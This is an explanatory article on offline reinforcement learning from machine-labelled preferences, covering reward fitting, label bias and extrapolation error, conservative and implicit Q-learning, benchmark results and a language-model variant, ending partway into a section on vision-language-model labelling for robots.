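# Offline reinforcement learning on automatically labelled preferences, and what conservative methods can correct

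## What it means to learn from a fixed set of machine-made preferences

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to choose actions that earn a high reward, a number that scores what the program does. The program usually learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns instead from a record of past behaviour that stays fixed during training. Often the record contains no rewards, only pairs of behaviours with the better one marked. These marks may come from an automatic labeller, a program or AI model that judges the pairs in place of a person.

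Training of this kind is cheap and fairly safe because robots don't risk falling during training and people don't have to read thousands of chatbot answers. But it optimizes a reward inferred from a machine's preference labels, and that reward can differ from the outcome people wanted. This mismatch is called proxy misspecification. Conservative, or pessimistic, methods keep the program close to behaviour covered by the data and penalize behaviour whose value can't be established from the data. Whether they also protect against a misspecified reward depends on the source of the error.

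### A robot arm and a chatbot

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) include a robot arm that must press a button among the tasks of *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences. At each moment the arm is in some state: the angles of its joints, the position of its gripper, the place of the button. It takes an action, a command to its motors, which moves it into a new state and earns a reward, perhaps higher the further the button has gone down. A run of states and actions is a trajectory, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it. In the notation of Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the return of a trajectory $\tau$ with $H$ steps is

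$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h R(s_h,a_h),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. The policy is the rule, here usually a neural network, that maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest average return.

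A chatbot fits a simpler version of the same scheme. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats the user's prompt as the state and the whole response as the action, with one reward for the whole response. The response does not determine the next prompt, so the episode ends after a single step and discounting is unnecessary. (Conversations with several turns, or chatbots that use tools, have a longer horizon.) A robot's error in estimating value at one step can spread to its estimate for the step before, but a one-step chatbot has only the error in the reward itself.

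### Two meanings of "offline"

The strict meaning of "offline" comes from robotics and control. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset that a behaviour policy, possibly unknown, produced before training began. The new policy does not act in the environment until training is finished. The paper's reasons for this restriction are that collecting data is expensive with robots and dangerous with cars or patients.

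Strictly offline training usually needs an extra step when the data contains preferences instead of rewards. The common pipeline, which *Beyond Reward* (2023) attributes to earlier work, fits a reward function to the labelled pairs, uses it to score every step in the fixed dataset, and then runs an ordinary offline algorithm on the scored data. Fitting a reward function is optional, however. In *Binary Reward Labeling*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) give +1 to every step of the chosen trajectory and −1 to every step of the rejected one, and prove that these are the best-fitting bounded rewards when no state-action pair appears more than once in the data. Direct preference optimization also needs no separate reward function, since it adjusts a language model on the pairs themselves. All of these methods are fully offline because they use no new behaviour and no new labels.

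Much language-model work uses a looser procedure, fixed-label training. A reward model, which scores responses, is first trained on a fixed set of comparisons. The policy then repeatedly generates new responses and is updated using the reward model's scores. Labelling ends before this loop starts, but the policy keeps producing behaviour that the labeller never evaluated.

Papers disagree about what to call that procedure. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, call it online and reserve "purely offline" for methods such as direct preference optimization. They trace the online procedure to a 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, but Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, cite the same paper as their example of the offline setting. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) calls both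 procedures "offline". *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) explains that this looser usage makes sense because the labelled log is fixed and the fitted model has no influence on what goes into it. Pace and Schölkopf (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the word differently. Their setup is "fully offline" in that nothing touches the real environment, but it gathers new preference labels on behaviour simulated by a learned model, so it is neither fully offline nor fixed-label training in the sense used here.

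A result about "offline" training may hold when only the preference labels are fixed but fail when the policy also generates no new responses, or the reverse. With only the labels fixed, the policy can drift to responses where the reward model's scores are unreliable, and training will then reinforce the errors. But fresh samples also make it possible to measure how far the policy has drifted. The usual measure is the KL divergence between the policy and a reference policy, typically the model that training started from, and estimating it in the usual direction requires samples from the current policy. Fully offline preference methods have no such samples, and Song and colleagues prove that these methods can end up infinitely far from the reference by this measure when the data cover only part of the possible responses.

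### From comparisons to a reward

Nearly all of these methods connect comparisons to rewards through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that the labeller marks the first as better is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

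Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. For the robot, the sum of the rewards over each clip replaces the single reward.

To fit a reward model, training runs the formula backwards. It adjusts the model so that the marks in the dataset become as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of

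$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

The loss is 0.13 for a pair that the reward model ranks correctly by a margin of 2, and 2.13 for a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same margin. Lambert explains that, in practice, the reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that converts its representation of the prompt and response into one number.

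The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to just one prompt changes no predicted comparison, so the data fix the rewards for each prompt only up to a constant. This does not affect the choice among responses to the same prompt, because *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same best policy, even with a KL penalty in the objective. But it does affect comparisons across prompts. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that the share of a reward's variation that lies between prompts can take any value from 0 up to (but excluding) 1, depending on shifts that do not affect the loss. Scores of 3 for an answer to one question and 2 for an answer to another therefore do not show which answer is better. *From Approximation to Emergence*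 (2026) recommends testing a reward model on held-out comparisons, on calibration and on the behaviour it leads to, and advises against reading its raw scores as absolute quality.

The free constant can make a robot behave worse. A fixed amount added to the reward at every step cancels when two clips have equal length, but if a policy can end an episode early, the constant rewards it for finishing sooner or later, depending on its sign. More broadly, Kaufmann and colleagues note that the reward model is trained to predict comparisons but then used to train an agent, and that this mismatch can itself produce a worse policy.

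The formula also assumes that the preference labels reflect a single scale, which rules out circular preferences. That scale need not be human. If a machine produced the labels, a reward model fitted perfectly to unlimited data recovers the machine's scale.

### Kinds of automatic labeller

The simplest labeller is a script that adds up the benchmark's true reward over each of two clips and marks the clip with the higher total as preferred. Researchers like scripts because they label clips instantly and because the same reward can then be used to grade the finished policy. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) still uses a synthetic labeller that follows the true reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* applied the same approach to text, using a sentiment classifier to mark which of two film-review continuations was more positive and also to provide the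 true reward.

Labels that a script computes from the task reward are "true" only because they are defined that way. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes a case from AntMaze, a simulated task in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze. A human judge noticed which way the robot was heading and marked the right clip, while the script marked the wrong one. The choice of labeller can also change which algorithm looks good. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports that one combination of reward model and conservative algorithm did much worse on scripted labels than on human ones, and warns against treating the two kinds of label as interchangeable.

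A vision-language model, which takes images along with text, can compare pictures from two robot clips against a written description of the task. It needs no reward function, so it can work where nobody has managed to write one, but it adds its own errors of perception.

For chatbots, a language model commonly serves as the judge that labels preferences. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for fully offline preference training of language models now come from a strong model that rates the outputs of other models. In one version, constitutional AI, the judge receives a prompt, a written principle and two responses labelled A and B, and picks the one that better fits the principle. Early systems checked whether "A" or "B" was the more probable next word; newer judges usually write out their reasoning first. Judges have known biases, such as GPT-4's tendency to favour longer answers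 and answers that resemble its own.

A reward model fitted to one set of comparisons can also label new pairs by marking whichever response it scores higher. This produces many more labels with little effort, but they add no new judgement and include the reward model's errors.

The pattern of a labeller's errors matters as much as their number. Lee and colleagues built scripted labellers that make deliberate errors. One flips 10% of its labels at random, so the better of two clips is still preferred in most comparisons if the same pair is labelled enough times. Another is short-sighted. It weights each step by 0.9 raised to the number of steps left in the clip, so a reward earned ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as one earned at the end. It can wrongly prefer a clip with a decent finish to one with an excellent start every time it compares them, and collecting more of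 its labels does not correct the error.

### Two errors in one example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. Half the responses in the dataset are A, half are B, and C never appears.

| Response | Share of data | True reward | Learned reward | What the learned reward shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1.0 | 0.6 | The best response, ranked below B |
| B | 50% | 0.2 | 1.0 | Label bias |
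| C | 0% | 0.0 | 2.0 | Extrapolation error |

Adding a constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so only the gaps between the learned scores carry information. The true rewards put A ahead of B by 0.8, so a labeller that followed them would mark A the winner 69% of the time. The learned rewards put B ahead by 0.4 because the labeller marked B the winner in about 60% of comparisons. The reward model has fitted its data accurately, but the data contain label bias, a consistent error in the labels that is present even where coverage is good. Ten times as many labels from the same source would only make the estimate of the wrong gap more precise.

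Weng and colleagues generalize this by assuming that each label has a probability $\alpha$ of coming from an arbitrary bad source. They bound how far a policy trained offline can fall short of the best one. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, but the other is proportional to $\alpha$ and does not shrink. A matching lower bound for the underlying estimation problem means that, in the worst case, no way of fitting the same labels can remove this second part.

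C's score of 2.0 comes instead from the way the network generalizes. No comparison contains C, so the loss would be the same if its score were −2.0. Perhaps B is longer than A and C is longer still, and the network has continued the trend. The labeller's bias would then have contributed to this error too. It still counts as extrapolation error, because the data do not determine C's score and comparisons that included C could correct it, provided the labeller judged them well. Optimization makes such errors harmful because a policy that searches for the highest learned reward will tend to find the poor responses that the reward model overrates, as Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*.

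Unrestricted training therefore settles on C, which has a learned reward of 2.0 and a true reward of 0. A strictly conservative method, which allows only responses found in the data, settles on B instead, with a true reward of 0.2. This is better than C but worse than copying the dataset without any optimization, which would average a true reward of 0.6.

A KL penalty is a softer restraint that behaves much the same way. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. If the reference policy matches the data, C's probability is zero at any strength. With $\beta=1$, the policy answers B 60% of the time and earns a true reward of 0.52. With a weaker penalty, $\beta=0.2$, it answers B 88% of the time and earns 0.30. The penalty limits the harm from B only by limiting how much the policy learns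 from the labels. Real language models give almost every response some small probability, so in practice the penalty penalizes responses like C heavily but does not exclude them.

Coverage explains why B is not ruled out. Song and colleagues measure coverage by the largest ratio between the probability a policy gives a response and the probability of that response in the data. A policy that always answers C has an infinite ratio, while policies that always answer A or always answer B each have a ratio of 2. A method that uses only coverage therefore cannot distinguish the best response, A, from the overrated one, B.

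This example was constructed so that conservatism would fall short. If the labels had ranked A above B, the same restriction would have led to A, and conservatism would have solved the whole problem. Real datasets lie somewhere between these extremes, and they don't include the true rewards that would reveal the errors. Experiments are therefore needed in the robot control and language model cases to find which of these errors a conservative method removes.

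## How conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning work

Each movement of a robot affects what it can earn later, so most offline algorithms for robots learn value functions. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return that a policy $\pi$ earns from state $s$ onwards. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ after that. If $s'$ is the next state, then

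$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^\pi(s')\big],$$

and $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the actions that $\pi$ takes in $s$.

Q-learning uses this relation to search for the best policy. For every logged step, it moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

which assumes that the robot will take the best-looking action in the next state. The finished policy picks the action with the highest $Q$ everywhere. Since each target contains an estimate of later value, estimates spread backwards from the end of a task to its beginning. The algorithm can therefore join the first half of one logged trajectory to the second half of another that passes through the same state. Researchers call this stitching, and it is how an offline policy can do better than any single trajectory in its data.

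### Why the maximum selects errors

The log supplies the next state $s'$, but the maximum covers every action the robot could take there, including actions that nobody tried. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions about such actions. A policy that improves on its data has to act differently from it somewhere, so some of its value estimates must concern behaviour outside the log. The difficulty is distribution shift, which means that a network learns from one distribution of inputs but the algorithm relies on its output for another.

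Suppose the log contains two actions at some state, with accurate values of 4 and 5. A third action, never tried, has a true value of 3, but the network estimates it at 9. The maximum is therefore 9 instead of 5. With $\gamma=0.99$, the target for the previous step is too high by $0.99\times4=3.96$, and if the route with the highest estimated value runs through this state, the estimate ten steps earlier is still too high by about 3.6. This can happen even if the network's errors aren't biased upwards, because with many untried actions some estimates will be too high, and the maximum selects from those.

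In ordinary Q-learning, the robot tries the overrated action, earns less than expected, and lowers its estimate. An offline algorithm can't try the action, so it gets no such evidence. Levine and colleagues show what happens when soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that trains a separate policy to maximize $Q$, learns from the logged data of a simulated two-legged runner. As training went on, the policy's real return rose and then dropped sharply. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the drop, even though it looked like overfitting.

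Unfamiliar states also cause problems, but only once the policy is running. During training, every state comes from the log, and only the actions can be new. After deployment, one odd action can take the robot to a state that is not in the log, where further mistakes are likely. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that copies perfect demonstrations and errs with probability $\epsilon$ on familiar states. Over $H$ steps, the best general bound on its mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$. It would grow only as $H\epsilon$ if the policy could collect corrections on the states it visits. For a 100-step task and a 1% error rate, ignoring constants, the first bound allows a mistake at every step, and the second allows about one mistake in total.

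### The main remedies

Policy constraints keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy, often with a KL penalty, so that training rarely evaluates $Q$ at actions unlike those in the data. This can hurt performance badly when the behaviour policy is poor. Levine and colleagues give the example of a log full of random actions. Such data cover every action, so an algorithm with no constraint can learn well from them, but a KL penalty pulls the policy back towards acting at random. Requiring only that the policy stay within the support of the data avoids this, because the policy can then concentrate on one good action, however rare it is in the log.

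Uncertainty penalties subtract from $Q$ an estimate of the network's uncertainty, such as the disagreement among several networks trained on the same data. They depend heavily on the quality of that estimate, and Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) judged in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that such methods had not generally performed well offline for this reason. Their method is a value penalty, which directly lowers $Q$ for actions that are more likely under the policy than in the data. In-sample learning goes further and computes value targets only from actions in the log, so training never uses the unreliable estimates for actions outside the log.

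### Conservative Q-learning

In its most common form, conservative Q-learning minimizes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu(\cdot\mid s)}\,Q(s,a)\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $\mu$ is the behaviour policy observed in the data, $y$ is the usual target (the reward plus the discounted value of the next state) and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is a smooth version of the maximum of $Q$, so minimizing it lowers the values of the actions that currently have the highest estimates. The second term has a minus sign, so minimizing the objective raises the values of actions in the data. The last term is ordinary value learning.

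The two penalty terms push each action's value down in proportion to $p(a\mid s)-\mu(a\mid s)$, where $p$ is the policy that picks actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$ and $\mu$ is the policy that produced the data. In the example of responses A, B and C, the learned rewards were 0.6, 1.0 and 2.0, and the data contained A and B equally often and never C. With those rewards as the values of $Q$, $p$ gives C a probability of 62%, B 23% and A 15%. The penalty therefore pushes C down with strength $0.62\lambda$, and pushes B up with $0.27\lambda$ and A up with $0.35\lambda$. The push fades as $p$ approaches $\mu$.

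Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\lambda$ and with high probability, the learned values satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\hat Q(s,a)\big]\le V^\pi(s)$$

at every state in the dataset, when the penalty's first term averages $Q$ over the policy $\pi$ itself. A similar result covers the smooth-maximum version as long as the policy changes slowly between updates. The policy then performs at least as well as its estimate, and the value of $\lambda$ that the proof requires falls as the data grow. The bound concerns the policy's average and does not hold for every action separately. A version with only the downward push does bound every action, but it underestimates more than it needs to. Adding the upward push tightens the bound on the average, at the price that common actions may end up overrated.

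The penalty also amounts to a limit on how far the policy moves. Kumar and colleagues show that the version with the policy-averaged penalty maximizes the return estimated from the data minus a multiple of

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}-1\right),$$

averaged over the states that the policy visits. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this sum as the Pearson chi-squared divergence between the two policies. It is 0 for a policy that copies the data in the example, 1 for a policy that always answers B, and infinite for any policy that sometimes answers C.

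In these guarantees, $V^\pi$ is the true value only with respect to the reward recorded in the data. The proofs allow for random noise in that reward and for a limited number of samples, but not for a reward that is consistently wrong, which matters a great deal when the labels are machine-made. A policy can be guaranteed to improve on its data under the learned reward and still get worse under the true one.

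The method performed best on logs that mix good and bad behaviour. Kumar and colleagues tested it on D4RL, a collection of fixed datasets that come mostly from simulated robots, with scores scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert. On a one-legged hopping robot with half random and half expert data, it scored 110.5, while the next best method scored 11.1. On data from a single policy, it mostly matched earlier methods. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that the method's scores on two mixed datasets fell as the share of random data grew, as one would expect from a penalty that measures distance from the whole mixture.

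### Implicit Q-learning, step by step

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) replaced the maximum over actions with an estimate of the value of the best actions in the log. Their algorithm never computes $Q$ for actions outside the log. It trains three networks, for $V$, $Q$ and the policy.

The first loss fits $V$ to the values of logged actions, but it treats errors in the two directions differently:

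$$L_V=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\big|\tau-\mathbf{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2\Big],\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

The number $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the trajectory $\tau$ in the return formula. The squared error gets weight $\tau$ when an action is worth more than $V$ and $1-\tau$ when it is worth less. With $\tau=0.5$, $V$ settles at the plain average. With $\tau=0.9$, errors for actions worth more than $V$ count nine times as much as errors for actions worth less, so $V$ moves up towards the better actions. Statisticians call the result the 0.9 expectile. For two equally common actions worth 0 and 10, the 0.9 expectile is 9.

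The second loss fits $Q$ with an ordinary squared error, using $V$ for the next state:

$$L_Q=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\Big[\big(r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

Training alternates between these two losses. Each round carries the value of good logged actions one step further back, as Q-learning would.

The third step turns the values into a policy, by copying the logged actions with unequal weights. It maximizes

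$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[e^{\eta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big].$$

The difference $Q(s,a)-V(s)$ is the advantage of an action, and the method is called advantage-weighted regression. The inverse temperature $\eta$ sets how sharply the weights differ. At $\eta=0$ every logged action counts equally and the policy imitates the data, which is behavioural cloning. At a large $\eta$ only the best logged actions count. Kostrikov and colleagues cap the weights at 100 so that a few actions can't dominate, and use the lower of two $Q$ estimates as a further guard against overestimating action values.

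Kostrikov and colleagues rejected the simpler option of dropping $V$ and applying the lopsided loss to $Q$ directly, because it would overvalue actions that occasionally lead to good states by luck. Suppose a robot can slam a button, which leads to a state worth 10 one time in ten and to a state worth 0 otherwise, or press it gently, which always leads to a state worth 3. Ignoring discounting, slamming is worth 1 on average. But the 0.9 expectile of its outcomes is 5, since the one good outcome gets nine times the weight of each bad one. A lopsided loss on $Q$ would therefore rank slamming above pressing. The ordinary squared loss averages over luck and gives the correct values, 1 and 3. Implicit Q-learning therefore uses the squared loss for $Q$ and keeps the lopsided loss for $V$, where it applies only to the choice among actions, which the robot controls.

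The same arithmetic shows that $V$ can fall well short of the best action's value when that action is rare in the data. If an action worth 10 makes up a tenth of the log at some state, and the rest are worth 0, then $V$ is 5 at $\tau=0.9$. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that $V$ approaches the value of the best action in the support of the data as $\tau$ approaches 1. However, very high settings make the optimization harder, so $\tau$ needs tuning.

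None of the three losses needs $Q$ at an unseen action. The losses for $V$ and the policy use state-action pairs from the log, and the loss for $Q$ evaluates the next state with $V(s')$, which takes no action as input. Policy-constraint methods are weaker in this respect because they still evaluate actions drawn from the new policy, though they keep those actions close to the data.

This protects the value estimates, but the final policy is a network that can still generalize badly, output an action that isn't in the log, or reach an unfamiliar state. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) mentions an alternative way to extract the policy, which is to train it to maximize $Q$ directly, with a cloning term to keep it near the data. This method evaluates $Q$ at the policy's own actions, so extrapolation error can return at the last step.

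### The three responses again

Each episode in the example ends after one response, so $Q$ equals the learned reward. Implicit Q-learning never uses C's inflated score, because C is not in the log.

With $\tau=0.9$, the loss for $V$ balances A with weight 0.1 against B with weight 0.9:

$$V=0.1\times0.6+0.9\times1.0=0.96.$$

The advantages are $-0.36$ for A and $+0.04$ for B. With $\eta=3$, the weights are $e^{-1.08}\approx0.34$ and $e^{0.12}\approx1.13$. The data contain A and B equally often, so the policy answers B with probability $1.13/(0.34+1.13)$, or about 77%. Its true reward is $0.77\times0.2+0.23\times1.0$, or about 0.39.

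The ratio of the two weights is $e^{3\times0.4}$ for any $V$, so the expectile does not affect the policy in a one-step problem. The policy is the one that a KL penalty of strength $1/\eta$, here $1/3$, would produce. The expectile matters only when $V$ at a later state is used to compute $Q$ at an earlier one.

Conservative Q-learning gives a similar answer. With $\lambda=1$ and a separate value for each response, it settles at about 0.70 for A and 0.90 for B. The upward push raises A's value above its learned reward, and the theorem permits a single action to be overrated in this way. The squared error does not counteract the penalty on C, so the penalty lowers C's value until it is too low to compete with A and B. B stays ahead of A at any $\lambda$ because the two are equally common. If A were much more common than B, a strong penalty would rank A first because of its frequency rather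 than its quality.

| Policy | Answers B | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the data | 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Implicit Q-learning, $\eta=0.5$ | 55% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Implicit Q-learning, $\eta=3$ | 77% | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Implicit Q-learning, $\eta=10$ | 98% | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Conservative Q-learning, highest value | 100% | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Unrestricted, always C | 0% | 2.00 | 0.00 |

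Both methods removed C but still favoured the mislabelled B. Every step that raises the learned reward lowers the true one, which also makes $\eta$ hard to choose. Someone tuning it by the learned reward would pick the largest value, even though the smallest gives the highest true reward. Kostrikov and colleagues used all three settings, for different groups of robot tasks.

### Benchmark results and later use

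Kostrikov and colleagues compared implicit Q-learning with earlier methods on D4RL. The table gives the total score for each group of tasks. "One-step" methods learn the value of the behaviour policy and then improve that policy once, without repeated look-ahead.

| Tasks (number of datasets) | Behavioural cloning | One-step | Conservative Q-learning | Implicit Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running and hopping (9) | 466.7 | 684.6 | 698.5 | 692.4 |
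| AntMaze (6) | 100.2 | 125.3 | 303.6 | 378.0 |
| Kitchen (3) | 154.5 | not reported | 144.6 | 159.8 |
| Robotic hand (8) | 104.5 | not reported | 93.6 | 118.1 |
| Training time | 10 minutes | about 20 minutes | 80 minutes | 20 minutes |

The methods that use values hardly differ on the running and hopping datasets, which contain many near-perfect trajectories. Repeated look-ahead matters more in AntMaze, where the harder mazes come with few or no good trajectories from start to goal, so a policy must stitch pieces together. On one of the two largest mazes, implicit Q-learning scored 47.5, conservative Q-learning 14.9 and the one-step method 0. But conservative Q-learning did better than implicit Q-learning on one of the small mazes (84.0 against 62.2).

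The same paper illustrates the mechanism with a toy maze in which only the goal gives a reward. The dataset has 1 optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. The one-step method averages over the random trajectories, so its values fall to almost zero a short way from the goal. Implicit Q-learning with $\tau=0.95$ carried the reward signal all the way back to the start.

Offline reinforcement learning as a whole looks less impressive on the kitchen and robotic-hand tasks. Kumar and colleagues had reported that only conservative Q-learning beat behavioural cloning on the hand tasks. Kostrikov and colleagues got much better results from cloning (63.9 against 34.4 on a pen-manipulation task with human demonstrations), which gave it a higher total score than conservative Q-learning. Implicit Q-learning was modestly ahead of both.

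For AntMaze, Kostrikov and colleagues subtracted 1 from every reward, following the dataset's creators. The task gives a reward only at the goal, so after the change every step before the goal is penalised. Preference labels leave this kind of per-step constant undetermined.

These scores date from 2021, and the method has since become more a standard component than a top performer. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced two algorithms that substantially outperform established baselines. They also criticise how methods have been compared, because many papers tuned their settings by running policies in the real environment, often without documenting it, although offline training is supposed to avoid this. The search over settings can be large. *Flow Q-Learning* (2025) tried eight combinations of expectile and inverse temperature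 for its implicit Q-learning baseline, and *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) searched a grid of 81 settings. The objection is stronger when labels are automatic, because running a policy in the real environment reveals the true reward, which the method was supposed to work without.

Researchers still use implicit Q-learning when they are studying something other than the algorithm. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) adopts it unchanged because of its strong record, and *Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation using Offline Reinforcement Learning on Sub-optimal Controllers* (2026) uses it to learn from imperfect robot controllers. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) compares ways of choosing which steps to label, and keeps implicit Q-learning as the fixed final stage. Its pipeline makes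 a deliberately low estimate of the reward from the few available labels, uses that estimate to fill in the rest of the log, and then trains the policy, so both the rewards and the learned values are conservative.

D4RL's rewards come from the simulator and define the task, so strong scores there are evidence that a method copes with extrapolation error when the reward is right, but not of how it handles biased labels.

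### The language version

*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) adapts implicit Q-learning to text. It treats each token, a word or piece of a word, as an action, and all the text so far as the state. The reward arrives only at the end of a turn. A single reply therefore takes many steps, and errors in the value estimates can spread from token to token as they do along a robot's trajectory.

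The system starts from GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. One copy learns to imitate the dataset. A second copy gets extra output layers, or heads, that estimate $Q$ for every possible next token and $V$ for the text so far, using the two losses of implicit Q-learning. There is no separately trained policy. At each step of writing, the system takes the imitation model's probability $\mu(a\mid h)$ for token $a$ after text $h$ and reweights it:

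$$\pi(a\mid h)\propto\mu(a\mid h)\,e^{\eta\,(Q(h,a)-V(h))}.$$

Snell and colleagues also tried the original weighted copying. Its best score on a dialogue task was slightly worse, but its results varied about six times as much when the settings changed.

Reweighting is risky because it uses $Q$ for every token in the vocabulary, including tokens that never followed such a text in the data. If a token has probability 0.001 and the network overrates its advantage by 2 while all other tokens have an advantage of 0, then at $\eta=4$ the factor $e^8$ raises its probability to about 75%. To prevent this, Snell and colleagues added the penalty from conservative Q-learning to the training loss. For tokens, this penalty is the cross-entropy loss of language modelling, so it requires nothing extra. The language version thus combines in-sample learning with a value penalty, since it no longer avoids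 unseen actions altogether.

In one of their tasks, a model asked questions about a hidden picture, and a program deducted 2 points whenever the answer was exactly "yes" or "no". This exact-match rule was known to miss answers such as "I can't tell" or "no it isn't", which a stricter program also penalized. Under the stricter program, the model trained on the exact-match rule scored −8.24, compared with −6.57 for a model trained on the stricter rule and −14.97 for a model trained with no such penalty. Training on the exact-match rule therefore produced most of the improvement that training on the stricter rule did.

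In their toxicity experiment, Snell and colleagues trained models on 4 million Reddit comments, which OpenAI's automatic toxicity filter scored as 0 if harmless, −5 if moderately toxic and −10 if toxic. The filter rates single comments instead of comparing pairs, but the training problem is otherwise the same as learning from automatically labelled preferences, because the data are fixed and a machine supplies the labels. A model that imitated all the comments averaged −3.51, one that imitated only the harmless comments averaged −0.74, and one trained with implicit language Q-learning averaged 0.0.

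In a small study, 41 participants agreed with the filter. None of their 164 ratings of comments from the best-scoring policy was "toxic", compared with 43 of 159 for the model that imitated everything. The method also worked despite random labelling errors. When Snell and colleagues randomly relabelled each moderately toxic comment as either harmless or fully toxic, the policy still scored 0.0, while imitation of the "harmless" comments worsened to −1.61. Imitation did worse because filtering the training data lets half of the relabelled comments through, whereas a value estimate averages out such noise.

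The filter measured only toxicity, and the comments got worse in other ways as the policy optimized the score. In the table, entropy measures the variety of the comments, and overlap (ROUGE-L) measures how much wording a comment shares with the one a person wrote.

| Policy | Filter score | Entropy (nats) | Overlap with human comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate all comments | −3.51 | 137.7 | 7 |
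| $\eta=4$ | −0.47 | 151.5 | 8 |
| $\eta=8$ | −0.12 | 79.2 | 7 |
| $\eta=16$ | −0.01 | 15.5 | 0.81 |
| $\eta=32$ | 0.00 | 2.0 | 0.35 |

Choosing evenly among about seven comments would give an entropy of 2 nats. At $\eta=4$, which keeps the policy closer to the data, variety and overlap were as good as in plain imitation, and people rated only 4 of 164 comments toxic. Raters shown sets of comments from both settings found the $\eta=4$ set more diverse in 282 of 289 comparisons. Conservatism therefore helped here, but only at a setting that one would not have chosen by filter score.

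A second reward on the same data gave +10 to comments with a positive number of upvotes. Policies trained for it had an entropy below 1 nat and scored at least 9.8 out of 10 according to a model that predicts upvotes. When Snell and colleagues ran the toxicity filter on those policies' comments, the average was −5.00 with no variation, so the filter had rated every comment moderately toxic.

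## Robot control learned from comparisons labelled by a vision-language model

Logs from real robots often contain camera images but no rewards. When a robot pulls a sleeve up someone's arm, for example, no sensor directly measures how much of the arm the sleeve covers. A vision-language model can use the images to supply preference labels. Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback*, built a complete system of this kind, Offline RL-VLM-F, and tested it in simulation and on a robot that helps people dress.

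The system adapts *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), an online method in which the robot keeps practising and the vision-language model keeps labelling images from its latest attempts. The offline version uses a fixed log of the robot's behaviour.

### From images to a policy

The system first draws pairs of images at random from the log. It sends each pair to the vision-language model with a one-line description of the goal and asks for a written analysis of how well the goal is achieved in each image. A second prompt includes this analysis and asks for a label of 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, or −1 if there is no visible difference. The system discards every pair labelled −1.

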